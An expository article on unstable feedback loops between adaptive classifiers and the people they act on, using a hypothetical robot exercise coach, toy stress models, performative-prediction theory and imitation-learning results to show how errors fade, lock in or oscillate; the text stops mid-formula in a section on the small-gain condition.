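# Unstable feedback between a classifier and the person its actions affect

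## How a classifier's error can return as its next input

Some machines sense the condition of the person using them and adjust what they do. An exercise program may lengthen a rest period when the user's heart races, and an experimental flight deck may hand a task back to a pilot whose attention has drifted. Such a machine contains a classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "stressed" or "climbing stairs" to a sensor signal. The label should match the user state, meaning the person's bodily or mental condition at that moment, but it is sometimes wrong. When the machine acts on a wrong label, it can change the person's state and therefore the classifier's next input, which doesn't happen when a program only sorts old recordings. The error may then fade, persist or grow.

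### A robot coach and a calm cyclist

A robot coach might supervise someone on an exercise bicycle and use a skin sensor to detect stress. Research systems roughly like this exist, such as the fitness coach in *SherpaAI* (2026), which combines cameras, heart rate and voice with a large language model and changes exercise intensity and rest periods during the workout.

The skin sensor measures conductance, which rises with sweating, and people sweat both when they are tense and when they pedal. Bosch (2026), in *Separating Acute Psychological Stress from Physical Exertion in Biometric Signals*, measured how the two effects combine. Nineteen people sat, walked and cycled, once calmly and once during a hard memory task with money at stake and an experimenter frowning at their mistakes. Among the fifteen with complete skin data, average conductance was 3.38 when sitting calmly and 4.44 when sitting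 under stress, and cycling raised these averages to 5.42 and 6.59. A designer who had tested the coach only on seated people could reasonably set the threshold for "stressed" at 4, but a calm cyclist would score well above that.

The coach's program acts on the wrong label by stopping the exercise and asking what is the matter. The designer fully controls this link from prediction to action. For example, the robot in *MindHelper* (2026) infers a person's mental state before it offers help, and its permitted outputs include "none" for when help would only disrupt.

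The interruption irritates the user, who was enjoying the ride. The evidence for this link, from action to user state, is weaker. In *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (2024), a study of how a robotic well-being coach should repair its mistakes, two participants gave interrupting the user as an example of a minor mistake. Another thought that an empathic repair could leave a user more frustrated. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) reports behaviour instead of opinions. In its dataset of robot mistakes outside the laboratory, 97.67% of the errors drew some reaction from the user. Smiling was among the most common reactions, so a robot's mistake does not reliably annoy people.

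Suppose the user does become irritated. Irritation makes the user sweat, which links user state to signal. On the stopped bicycle, a calm person's reading would drift down towards 3.38 and the "stressed" label would clear, but the reading of someone as tense as Bosch's seated participants would stay near 4.44. The coach compares that reading with its threshold and again labels the user "stressed", this time correctly. This link from signal to next prediction completes the feedback loop that began with the classifier's error.

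The arithmetic is only an illustration. Conductance varied widely between people (the standard deviation in calm cycling was 3.90), so one fixed threshold would misclassify many of them. Also, no device acted on the readings of Bosch's participants, so the experiment tests only the link from user state to signal.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem because it compares labels with the states people were in when the signals were recorded. On that test, the coach's second label counts as correct. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that nobody can determine the consequences of an AI system's outputs without considering how people respond to them over time. Their formal model treats the person and the machine as one system, in which the person's next internal state depends on the present one, on the machine's action, and on what the person does and observes. In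 their driving example, a car approaches a traffic jam at speed. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it can put the car where braking can no longer prevent one. The coach's interruption likewise causes no immediate harm, but whether it was a mistake depends on how it then affects the cyclist.

### Feedback, gain and stability

In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) use the word "feedback" for a connection between two or more changing systems in which each influences the other. The loop is closed if the connections form a cycle, so that a system's output affects its own later input, and open if one of those connections is missing. Reasoning from cause to effect is awkward in a closed loop because, for example, the classifier's label irritates the cyclist and that irritation leads to the next label.

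Positive feedback enlarges a disturbance, and negative feedback opposes it. Neither term implies that the feedback is good or bad. The governor on a steam engine is a classic case of negative feedback. When the engine speeds up, spinning balls swing outwards and close the throttle, which slows the engine.

Loop gain, g, is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small error. An error of size 1 becomes g after one trip, g² after two, and so on. The error shrinks if g = 0.5 (1, 0.5, 0.25) and grows if g = 1.5 (1, 1.5, 2.25). A negative gain flips the error's sign on each trip, so the error oscillates, shrinking if g = −0.5 and growing if g = −1.5. A loop is stable if a small disturbance dies out instead of growing or oscillating without end, which in this simple arithmetic means a gain between −1 and 1.

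A stable loop can still have a large error. If the sensor adds the same offset d on every trip, the error e settles where e = ge + d, so e = d/(1 − g), where g is the gain. A gain of 0.5 doubles the offset, and a gain of 0.9, at which the loop is still stable, multiplies it by ten.

The gain of the whole loop is the product of the gains of its four links, so the error cannot feed back if any link has a gain of zero. Bosch found that the stress task had no reliable effect on heart rate after accounting for physical activity. A coach that relied on heart rate alone could well mistake pedalling for stress, but the irritation it then caused would hardly change the heart rate reading.

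In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) warn against treating "positive" as another word for unstable. Real systems have limits that can stop an error from growing. Sweat glands saturate, and a coach can do no more than stop the exercise. The loop then settles at a new level, which may be a bad one. Pagan and colleagues do say that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, where the response stays proportional to the disturbance. That claim is too strong for gain as defined here, because at a gain of 0.5 the feedback is positive and the error still fades.

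Negative feedback can also be unstable if the correction is too large, as with g = −1.5, or too late. A coach that averages its sensor readings over 40 seconds will keep easing the exercise after the user has recovered, because the average still includes earlier readings. By the time it stops, the user may be well past the target in the other direction. Pagan and colleagues add that the same system can show positive feedback to slow disturbances and negative feedback to fast ones, or the reverse.

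A small error changes no label and has no effect when the reading is far below the threshold of 4, but it triggers a full interruption when the reading is just below it. The coach therefore has no single gain, and testing it at one level of exertion reveals little about how it behaves at another.

### Lock-in, oscillation and a fading signal

In lock-in, a false label becomes true and the device's action keeps it true. The irritated cyclist is an example, since Bosch's averages for stressed people lie above the threshold both on and off the pedals. In *Closing the loop*, Ninaus and Sailer (2022) imagine a similar start in education, where an online course wrongly concludes that a learner has failed to understand a chapter and repeats it, and the learner loses motivation. Their example ends there, but if the learner then skims the repeated chapter and fails the quiz, the course's conclusion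 has become true. Whether a loop ends in lock-in depends on the device's authority, which is how far its action can move the user state, and mathematical models can give the exact condition.

The same coach with the same threshold fails differently with a more patient user. The calm cyclist's reading is 5.42, so the coach stops the exercise. At rest the reading falls towards 3.38, the label clears and the exercise resumes, and then the reading climbs past 4 again. Because of this oscillation, the user never gets a proper workout despite being calm throughout. Designs prone to oscillation are common. The systematic review *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* found that most of the adaptive systems it covered switch between two levels, and only four studies used graded steps. In one of the reviewed studies, adaptation did not improve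 the experience and participants reported more negative effects. The review takes this as a sign that crude switching may disrupt more than it helps, but one such result cannot show that oscillation was the cause.

In the remaining outcome, the signal becomes steadily harder to read. Suppose a device measures the variation between successive heartbeats, which tends to shrink under stress, and responds to "stressed" by suggesting a walk. In Bosch's seated participants, the stress task lowered this measure by 1.19 standard deviations from their calm baseline. The gap between calm and stressed was only 0.26 during walking and 0.08 during cycling. If the device responds to each unclear reading by requesting brisker movement, it removes the difference it needs to detect. These gaps come from small groups, and Bosch found no statistically reliable stress effect on the measure overall, but exertion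 clearly obscured the difference. A device's action can disturb its sensor in other settings too, as when an implanted defibrillator shocks the heart whose rhythm it reads.

### The slower loop through retraining

The feedback described so far can happen within minutes, while the program stays the same and only its input changes. A retraining loop is slower. It trains the model's next version on data shaped by the current version's actions. Suppose the coach asks for a stress rating only after it has interrupted someone. Its maker then collects ratings mainly from cyclists irritated by the interruption, and the next version learns to associate the signals of calm cycling with stress. Switching off retraining would end this loop but not the faster one.

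Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by which part of the system a decision changes. They checked their five classes against 24 papers on fairness in automated decisions. Those papers are about loans, policing and recommendations, so the last column below extends the scheme to a new kind of case.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | The robot coach |
|---|---|---|---|
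| Sampling | Who remains in the system | People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant | Easily irritated users stop using the coach |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's opinion | The interruption makes a calm user tense |
| Feature | The measured characteristics only | A repaid loan raises a credit score | The user gestures at the robot, and movement raises the reading |
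| ML model | Which data reach the training set | A hiring program learns only about people it hired | The coach collects ratings only after interruptions |
| Outcome | The result that later serves as a training label | A higher interest rate makes default likelier | An interrupted user reports stress |

The fast loop is an individual loop when the user becomes tense and a feature loop when only the signal changes. Both can run at once, and readings from a single skin sensor are not enough to distinguish them. The retraining loop corresponds to the ML model loop, and also to the outcome loop when the action has changed the label itself. Pagan and colleagues also describe adversarial versions, in which people respond strategically. A cyclist who learns to keep the reading low by slowing down whenever the robot turns its head has created an adversarial feature loop.

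### The case for self-correction

Many people who design such systems expect a closed loop to reduce errors, because the device keeps measuring after it acts and so gets evidence about whether the action worked. Fairclough calls this second-order adaptation in *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis*. For example, a program detects frustration and offers help. If frustration persists or rises, the program tries something else, perhaps calming music, and checks again. Over many sessions, it builds a record of what works for that user.

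Parts of this feedback loop already exist. *Exploring Causality for HRI* (2025) draws on a four-week trial of VITA, a robotic well-being coach with a module that checks for signs of discomfort in the user and for the robot's own errors, such as talking over someone. A module like this would often have human reactions to use as input. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, people volunteered information after 58.14% of the robot's errors, but their reactions took 18.81 seconds on average to appear, which delays any correction based on them.

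Simulation also supports the hopeful view, provided that the system's actions leave people unchanged and its new readings of them are accurate. Pagan and colleagues modelled a recommender system that at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their feature loop, each round brought new, accurate information about what users liked, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. In their individual loop, the recommendations changed the interest itself. Users who began above the midpoint moved up and the others moved down, until the population split and stayed split. The robot coach meets neither condition if its interruption annoys the user and its sensor registers annoyance as strain.

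This is also the weak point of second-order adaptation, because the system normally checks the effect of its action through the same sensors that led to the original mistake. If tension rises after a coaching program steps in, the program has to determine whether the exercise or its own intervention caused the rise. If it attributes the rise to the exercise, it will step in again. Fairclough concedes that unreliable signals would fundamentally compromise the learning. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, notes that the same physiological reading may reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor, and warns that repeated adaptation must not reinforce a wrong interpretation. Vogl therefore asks for separate evidence, in each application, of how the intervention affects the person and the signals used for later decisions.

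A series of experiments shows why this can't be determined from the design alone. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used brain waves to switch a task between manual and automatic control. They deliberately ran the loop under both negative and positive feedback, expecting it to be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive, and judged each brain-wave index by how well it produced that contrast. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the work with 36 students and three hand-written indices of engagement, assigning twelve students to each. Under negative feedback, a falling index gave the student manual control of a tracking task and a rising index returned control to the computer. Positive feedback reversed the rule. All four links in the loop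 were active, but no one deliberately introduced a wrong label to trace its effects.

Among the 18 students with performance data, average tracking error was 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive feedback. Negative feedback should also have produced more switches than positive feedback, because it keeps pushing the index back. It did so consistently for only one of the three indices, beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta power (three frequency bands of the brain's electrical activity). The other two showed no consistent pattern and, if anything, tended towards more switches under positive feedback. Freeman had fixed only the sign of the link from prediction to action, and the rest of the loop depended on the students' brains and the choice of index.

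## Mathematical models of a single loop

Unlike Freeman's experiment, a mathematical model fixes every link in the loop by assumption. It gives exact conditions under which an error fades, locks in or oscillates, but it can't prove how a real loop behaves.

### Two false alarms and a tipping point

Let x be a user's stress, from 0 for calm to 1 for very tense, and let a device take a reading at regular steps. From one step to the next, stress changes like this:

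x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + b·p(x(t)), where p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5)))

The first term describes recovery, in which a user whom the device leaves alone keeps 60% of their stress from one step to the next. In the second term, p is the strength of the classifier's "stressed" reading, which is close to 0 for a calm user, 0.5 at the midpoint and close to 1 for a tense user. The device acts with strength p, and its action always adds stress, as the robot coach's interruption did for the irritable cyclist. The device's authority, b, is here the amount of stress that a full-strength action adds in one step.

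The equation includes all four links in the loop. The factor b represents the links from prediction to action and from action to user state, and the curve p(x) represents the links from user state to signal and from signal to the next prediction. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a user.

At a resting state, stress stays the same from step to step, so the 0.4x that the user loses must equal the b·p(x) that the device adds. With b = 0.4, this happens at three levels of stress: about 0.007, exactly 0.5 and about 0.993. The two outer states are stable. The middle one is a tipping point, because a user who starts at 0.49 drifts down to the calm state and one who starts at 0.51 drifts up to the stressed state.

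Suppose a loose electrode causes one false alarm in a calm user, so that p is 1 for a single step. Stress jumps to about 0.40. The next reading is accurate and fairly weak, at 0.28, and stress falls to 0.35, then 0.29, 0.21 and 0.15. If a second false alarm immediately follows the first, stress reaches 0.64, which is past the tipping point. Even if the electrode works perfectly from then on, the classifier correctly reads a tense user, the device acts, and stress climbs through 0.71 and 0.78 towards 0.993. This is lock-in, and the final reading of 0.993 is accurate.

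The two false alarms don't have to be consecutive. A false alarm pushes the user's stress past 0.5 whenever it is already above one sixth, and after the first alarm it stays above that level for three more steps. A second alarm therefore causes lock-in after up to three accurate readings, but not after four. So if two classifiers are both wrong once in fifty readings, the one whose errors come in runs is much more dangerous in a loop. Runs are likely when the cause of the error persists, as when a skin sensor reads pedalling as stress for as long as someone pedals.

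The same arithmetic, in reverse, determines when the user leaves the high state. If the device skips one action, stress drops to 0.60 and climbs back, but if it skips two in a row, stress drops to 0.36 and the user recovers.

### Why a gain below one is enough but not required

To find the loop gain, suppose that the reading rises by a small amount δ and stays there. The device adds an extra bδ of stress at every step, and 60% of the earlier extra carries over each time. The total settles at bδ(1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …), which equals bδ/(1 − 0.6). This extra stress then raises the reading by p′(x) times as much, where p′(x) is the slope of the curve p. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies the error by

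gain = b·p′(x)/(1 − 0.6)

The slope is steepest at x = 0.5, where it is 2.5. With b = 0.4, the gain is also 2.5 there but 0.07 at the two stable states, so an engineer who tested only calm users might well conclude that the loop is safe.

If the gain is below one at every level of stress, lock-in is impossible. When a calm person and a tense person use the same device, the difference between their stress levels shrinks at every step, so both end up at the same level and there is no second resting state to get stuck in. In this model, the gain is below one everywhere only when b is below 0.16.

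The condition is stricter than necessary. At b = 0.2 the gain still reaches 1.25, yet even constant false alarms cannot push stress above 0.5, and there is no longer a high resting state. The gain describes whether a difference between two levels of stress grows. Lock-in also requires the device to add stress as fast as the user sheds it, which never happens at b = 0.2. The gap between two users near 0.5 grows by about 10% in one step, but both users' stress is already falling. A high resting state first appears when b reaches about 0.317.

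| Authority b | Highest gain | Stress under endless false alarms | Stable states when readings are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.375 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 0.75 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.007 and 0.993 |

A loop without lock-in can still do harm. At b = 0.3, a user whose stress has been raised to 0.75 by false alarms eventually recovers, but stress stays above 0.5 for twelve more steps because the device keeps responding to the stress it caused. Limiting authority is an obvious remedy in the model, but it also limits any good the action does.

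### Soothing devices that never settle

Now reverse the sign, so that the action calms the user. Suppose the user is exercising, which adds 0.4 at every step, and the device subtracts up to 0.4:

x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + 0.4 − 0.4p(x(t))

The resting state is 0.5. Near it, each step multiplies an error by 0.6 − 0.4 × 2.5 = −0.4, so an error of 0.1 becomes −0.04, then 0.016, and dies out. With a classifier twice as sharp (20 in place of 10 in the formula for p), the factor is −1.4, so small errors grow until the user's state switches between about 0.41 and 0.59 at every step.

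Delay has a similar effect on the original classifier. If the device acts on a reading two steps old, stress swings between roughly 0.26 and 0.74, with a peak every seven or eight steps.

Without delay, the device settles even though the formula above gives a gain of −2.5. The rule that a stable loop has a gain between −1 and 1 assumes that each trip round the loop finishes before the next begins. Here the device takes a new reading while stress is still changing, so it can ease off in time. Delay removes that advantage, but if the gain is between −1 and 1 everywhere, this loop stays stable however old the readings are.

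### Lippi's Action Error

The stress model uses a fixed formula for the classifier. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) instead analyses a neural network that learns from recordings of a machine and then helps control it. Lippi had seen networks for legged robots and exoskeletons (wearable robotic braces) do well on recordings but worse once they controlled the hardware.

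In the set-up, a physical system moves from its present state x to its next state according to x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where u is the control signal. A simple hand-tuned controller keeps the system steady while an engineer records data. The engineer trains the network on the recordings, freezes its parameters θ and adds the network's output to the controller's. The trained parameters differ from the best ones for the task by an error θ̃. Because its output changes the system's state, the network now receives states that were not in its training data. Lippi calls the resulting loss of performance the Action Error.

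To calculate the size of the effect, Lippi tracks the sensitivity S, which is how far the state moves for a small change in the parameters. It follows a recursion:

S(k+1) = Φ·S(k) + Λ

Φ is the share of an existing displacement that carries over to the next step, including the network's own reaction to it. Λ is the new displacement that the parameters cause at this step. If Φ makes displacements shrink, S settles where S = ΦS + Λ, and the state ends up displaced by

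Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃

Here I is the identity matrix, the counterpart of the number 1. The formula is a many-dimensional version of d/(1 − g), the settled error of a stable loop with a constant sensor offset. The displacement is zero only if the parameter error leaves the control signal unchanged. Near the best operating point, the loss from the displacement grows with the square of its size.

The proof assumes that the original controller stays on as a stable inner loop, so that displacements die out for any frozen setting of the network. It therefore shows that the system settles a limited distance from the right place, but it doesn't show runaway. In the stress model, the counterpart of Φ is 0.6 + b·p′(x), which reaches 1.6 at the tipping point when b = 0.4, so small displacements there grow. Lock-in depends on this growth, which Lippi's assumption rules out.

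A simulation went further than the proof. Lippi used a Duffing oscillator, a standard test system with a cubic term, as a stand-in for an exoskeleton joint:

x(k+1) = 1.05x(k) + 0.15x(k)³ + u(k) + noise

The network learned from 150 samples of a gentle wave, in which the cubic term barely shows, and then had to help the joint follow a much larger one. With the network frozen after training, the system diverged in 64 of 100 runs. Lippi averages only the other 36, where the mean squared tracking error was 0.2037 for the controller alone, 0.1218 with the frozen network, and 0.0044 when the network kept learning in small, capped updates. The frozen network appears to beat the controller only because these averages leave out the runs that diverged. Continued learning with fast, uncapped updates raised the error to 19.31. An older adaptive method with a simpler internal model stayed bounded, with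 an error of 0.0062.

The divergence shows that a displacement can carry a system out of the region where the proof holds. However, Lippi closed the loop and also changed the task. The larger wave would have taken the joint outside the training data whatever the network did, so the 64 failures don't measure the harm done by the network's own actions. The simulation models how an action changes the state and how that state affects the next output, but it includes no classifier or user.

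### Retraining on people whom the model has changed

Lippi's continued learning is a fast version of the retraining loop. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the main theory of the slower version in *Performative Prediction*, their name for predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ again stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. The maker collects data from D(θ), fits a new model, deploys it and repeats. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has shaped gives back the same model.

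Whether repeated retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, is how far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- β is how strongly a shift in the data, or in the parameters, changes the slope of the training loss (the penalty for wrong predictions).
- γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the best model.

A change in the model shifts the data by at most ε times as much, and fitting to the shifted data moves the next model by at most β/γ times that shift. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the difference between two models by at most εβ/γ, which acts as the loop's gain. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed, for each of their assumptions, a case in which that assumption fails and retraining never converges.

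One of their examples has a feature X that is either +1 or −1 and an outcome that occurs with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where the last term is the model's own influence. Retraining turns θ into μ + εθ, so the model settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), which again has the form d/(1 − g). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, that is 0.25. The model with the smallest error on the data it produces has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. Its error is smaller because more extreme predictions influence people more, which makes the outcome less random. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call this route to accuracy steering and distinguish it from learning. A stress detector that its maker judges only by accuracy could score better by steering its users into stress.

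Predictions can also prompt actions that make them wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers extra care to patients whom a model expects to return, to keep them from returning. In a minimal version by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 if it predicts less. With repeated retraining, the prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no single model is stable.

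That example involves a threshold, as do most devices that act on labels. A tiny change in the model can move a person across the threshold and change the action completely, so no finite ε describes the response. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, which shows a response to the model's action, although over years rather than minutes.

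Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by choosing at random among several versions of the model. They proved that a suitable mixture is stable however people respond. The versions can come from any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Another of their papers, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), describes the older limits on influence as plainly false in practice and greatly reduces the number of versions a maker has to try out on people.

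Stability in this sense means the maker has no reason to retrain, but it can still be uncomfortable for the people affected because their outcomes may keep changing. In the alternating example, a stable mixture uses a prediction just above one half on some occasions and just below it on others, so the outcome keeps jumping between 0 and 1.

### People with memory, and models that stay fixed

In the original theory, data depend only on the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) is closer to the case of the robot coach, because stress carries over from one moment to the next. In this paper, the next distribution depends on both the model and the present distribution, and ε limits the influence of each. The condition for retraining at every round is stricter than in the original theory, requiring ε(1 + β/γ) to be below 1.

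Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference with an outcome that follows d(t+1) = 1 + εd(t) + εθ, where retraining sets θ to the latest outcome. Each round multiplies the gap between successive models by 2ε, with one ε coming from people's memory and the other from the change in the model. With ε = 0.6, the gap widens each round, although the condition without memory would have guaranteed convergence. Since β is never smaller than γ, the stricter condition always needs ε below one half. A user who keeps 60% of their stress between steps exceeds that limit, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for a maker who retrains after every reading. They also study a slower schedule, in which the maker leaves each model in use until people have nearly settled before retraining.

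Most of this theory does not cover a classifier that never changes. If the population has no memory, a fixed model produces the same data forever, so there is no loop to study. However, Brown and colleagues show that if ε is below 1, repeated use of one fixed classifier brings the population to a single resting distribution, wherever it started. If ε is 1 or more, the population may "thrash", for instance by alternating between two distributions. In the stress model, the counterpart of ε is the largest value of 0.6 + b·p′(x), so the result applies when b is below 0.16. The gain condition gives the same limit, which is conservative for the same reason.

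*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) tracks the model's errors instead of its parameters. In its simulations, new records that depend on the model's predictions gradually replace the original data. "Usage" is the share of new records that a prediction influences. "Adherence" measures how closely people follow the prediction, on a reversed scale where 0 means they follow it exactly. An influenced outcome equals the prediction plus random noise, whose variance is adherence times the model's current squared error. At full usage, each complete replacement of the data multiplies the error variance by roughly the adherence value, so adherence acts as a gain.

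The theorem gives conditions under which the errors must shrink to zero or spread without limit. With 2,000 synthetic records and full usage, the errors collapsed at an adherence of 0 and spread at 3. They stayed about the same at a usage of 0.1 and an adherence of 0.9. The collapse is the more deceptive result because the model seems to become perfect as its own predictions replace the answers. The same could happen to a stress classifier if its maker retrained it on self-reports from users who had simply accepted its label.

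### How small action errors compound in learned robots

A fixed program can also go wrong quickly within a single run. Researchers have studied this for more than fifteen years in robots that learn by copying an expert. The robot's policy, the program that chooses an action for each observation, learns from situations that the expert reached, but when it runs, its own actions determine which situations it meets.

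*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the early worst-case bound. If a robot's policy errs with probability q at each step in the expert's situations, the robot can make as many as T²q errors on average in a run of T steps. Each step has a chance q of producing the first error, after which the robot may end up somewhere the expert never went and get every remaining step wrong. With T = 100 and q = 0.001, isolated errors would average 0.1 per run, but the bound is 10.

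The growth is proportional to T only if the expert could recover from any single error within a few steps and the policy's error rate is low in the situations it reaches itself. To meet the second condition, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a method in which the learned policy controls the robot, the expert supplies the right action for every situation it reaches, and the policy retrains on all the data collected so far. This retraining loop repairs errors, and it differs from the loop of Veprikov and colleagues because the correct answers come from outside the loop.

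Later results depend on the kind of action. When a program chooses among separate options, such as words, a suitable training method can remove the penalty for long runs, but movements are harder. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic policy can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the robot is stable both by itself and under the expert. In their proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems equally well, and the actions that suit one destabilise the other. The learner could stay safe by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be copying the expert. In one of their simulations, doing nothing gave larger errors than any learned policy at first, but smaller ones later.

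This result is a reason for caution about Lippi's assumption, because a stable machine with a stable expert can still become unstable when it is controlled by a network that imitates the expert with small errors. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this instability, including training data that cover a wide range of situations and action chunking, in which the policy plans several movements and carries them out before taking a new observation.

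One explanation for the success of chunking is that the physical system damps small errors by itself while the policy isn't reacting. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this on twelve simulated robot-arm tasks, such as lifting an object or turning on a tap. At thousands of moments, Goyal changed one movement by a small error typical of the policy's own and measured how far the arm then strayed from an otherwise identical run. In one condition the robot replayed the rest of its planned movements, and in the other the policy closed the loop by making a new plan at every step. Goyal counted an error as growing or shrinking only if the fitted trend was statistically clear and amounted to at least a doubling or halving over the measurement period.

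Without replanning, over 24 steps, errors clearly shrank at no more than 5.5% of moments in any dataset and clearly grew at 3.2% to 31.3%. Most moments showed no strong trend. Replanning often stopped the clear growth but seldom reduced errors, which clearly shrank at only 3 to 88 moments per task, compared with hundreds at which they did not. A policy trained only on good demonstrations had few examples of getting back on course.

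The share of growing errors depended heavily on the length of the measurement. In recorded demonstrations of the lifting task, it was 69.7% over the first eight steps and 21.1% over 24. The runs separated quickly and then stayed about the same distance apart. A short test could therefore suggest runaway in a loop whose errors soon level off, while a fast initial jump could go unnoticed in a long test. Goyal did not measure whether the robots completed their tasks, so the results don't show that frequent replanning is worse overall. The results cover the full machine loop, from the policy's action through the robot and its surroundings to the next observation, but that loop does not include a human user.

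### Guarantees when the sensor reading is learned

Unlike in these robot studies, where the fault begins in the action, the robot coach's fault begins in perception, so a guarantee for such a controller requires a bound on the classifier's error. That bound usually can't be a single number, because a classifier becomes less accurate as its inputs get further from its training data.

The stress equation shows how an argument of this kind works. Suppose accurate readings would leave the user at a resting state that the training data cover well. Let d be the distance that misreadings have moved the user from that state, and suppose the reading is wrong by at most m + Ld. Here m is the error in familiar conditions and L is how quickly it worsens with distance. A lasting reading error of size 1 moves stress by b/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5b. The extra stress also raises the accurate part of the reading,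 which adds at most G times d, where G is the loop's highest gain. The distance therefore settles at no more than

d = 2.5b·m/(1 − G − 2.5b·L)

This holds only if G + 2.5b·L is below 1, so it fails at b = 0.4, where G alone is 2.5. With b = 0.1, G is 0.625. If m is 0.05, the user then strays by at most 0.05 when L is 0.5, and by at most 0.2 when L is 1.25. If L is 1.5 or more, the argument sets no limit, and the only remaining bound is 0.25, the stress that endless false alarms would produce. Whether the argument works does not depend on the familiar error m, which an ordinary accuracy test measures.

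The bound must also lie within the range of distances over which the engineer measured L. If the engineer measured L only up to a distance of 0.1, a bound of 0.2 is useless, because the user may reach states where the classifier is far worse than L implies.

An engineer can estimate m, L and the steepest slope of p by recording people in many conditions while the device takes no action. These recordings test the links from user state to signal and from signal to prediction. The remaining number, b, depends on what the action does to the person.

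### The unmeasured response of the person

The stress model has no lock-in when b is 0.3, but at 0.4 two badly timed false alarms are enough to cause it. A real user's b would also change over time. If someone got used to being interrupted, their b might drift from 0.4 to 0.3, where the high state disappears, and they would recover. If they found each interruption more annoying than the last, b would rise, and a device that had passed every test in the first week could lock in during the second. People also adapt on purpose, which adds a second loop with its own gain.

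The theories of retraining have the same gap. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that people respond by a fixed rule, let alone to measure how sensitive that rule is. Both Brown and colleagues and Perdomo and colleagues simulate credit scoring with starting data from real borrowers, but they use a formula to determine how those borrowers react to the model.

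Records from a device already in use are a poor guide to the effect of its actions, for a reason Lippi describes in machines. While a controller is running, its signals depend on the same disturbances that move the system, so a network trained on the recordings can attribute the effect of a disturbance to the control signal. If the coach interrupts whenever a cyclist's stress begins to rise on a long hill, the records will show interruptions followed by more stress even if the interruptions have no effect. With a soothing device, the same bias would hide a real benefit. To separate the effect of the action from that of the disturbance, the maker would have to withhold the action at random on some occasions and compare what happens next.

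## Analysing errors that pass through several loops

The stress model contains one loop, but a device may run several at once, and an error in one can spread to the others. Testing each loop separately is not enough, because an error that would fade in either of two loops alone can persist by passing back and forth between them.

### Two stable loops that are unstable together

Let a and b be the errors in two loops. At each step, each loop keeps 0.6 of its own error and receives 0.5 of the other loop's error:

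a(t+1) = 0.6a(t) + 0.5b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + 0.6b(t)

When the two loops are disconnected, an error of 1 in either loop shrinks to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22 over three steps. If the loops are connected and their errors start at a = 1 and b = 0, a still falls to 0.6 at the first step, but b rises to 0.5. Each error then adds to the other, so a rises to 0.61, 0.67 and 0.73 over the next three steps and is above 1 again by the eighth. An engineer who watched only a, and only for one step, would see no difference between the connected and disconnected loops.

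Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the errors is multiplied by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 at every step. Subtracting them shows that the difference is multiplied by 0.1. These two factors are the eigenvalues of the system. The larger, 1.1, determines the long-run behaviour, so each error eventually grows by 10% a step.

If the cross-link is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 0.9 and the error dies out, but slowly. The combined error takes seven steps to halve, whereas an error in a disconnected loop takes two. The system changes from stable to unstable at a cross-link of 0.4.

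### The small-gain condition

The small-gain condition is a way to check whether two connected loops are stable without following every step. It requires that an error be smaller after passing from one loop to the other and back.

To apply it, hold b at 1. As in the stress model, a settles where its loss equals what it receives, so 0.4a = 0.5 and a = 1.25. This is the gain from the second loop to the first, γ₁₂. The gain in the other direction, γ₂₁, is also 1.25 here. The pair is stable if

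γ₁₂ · γ₂₁ < 1

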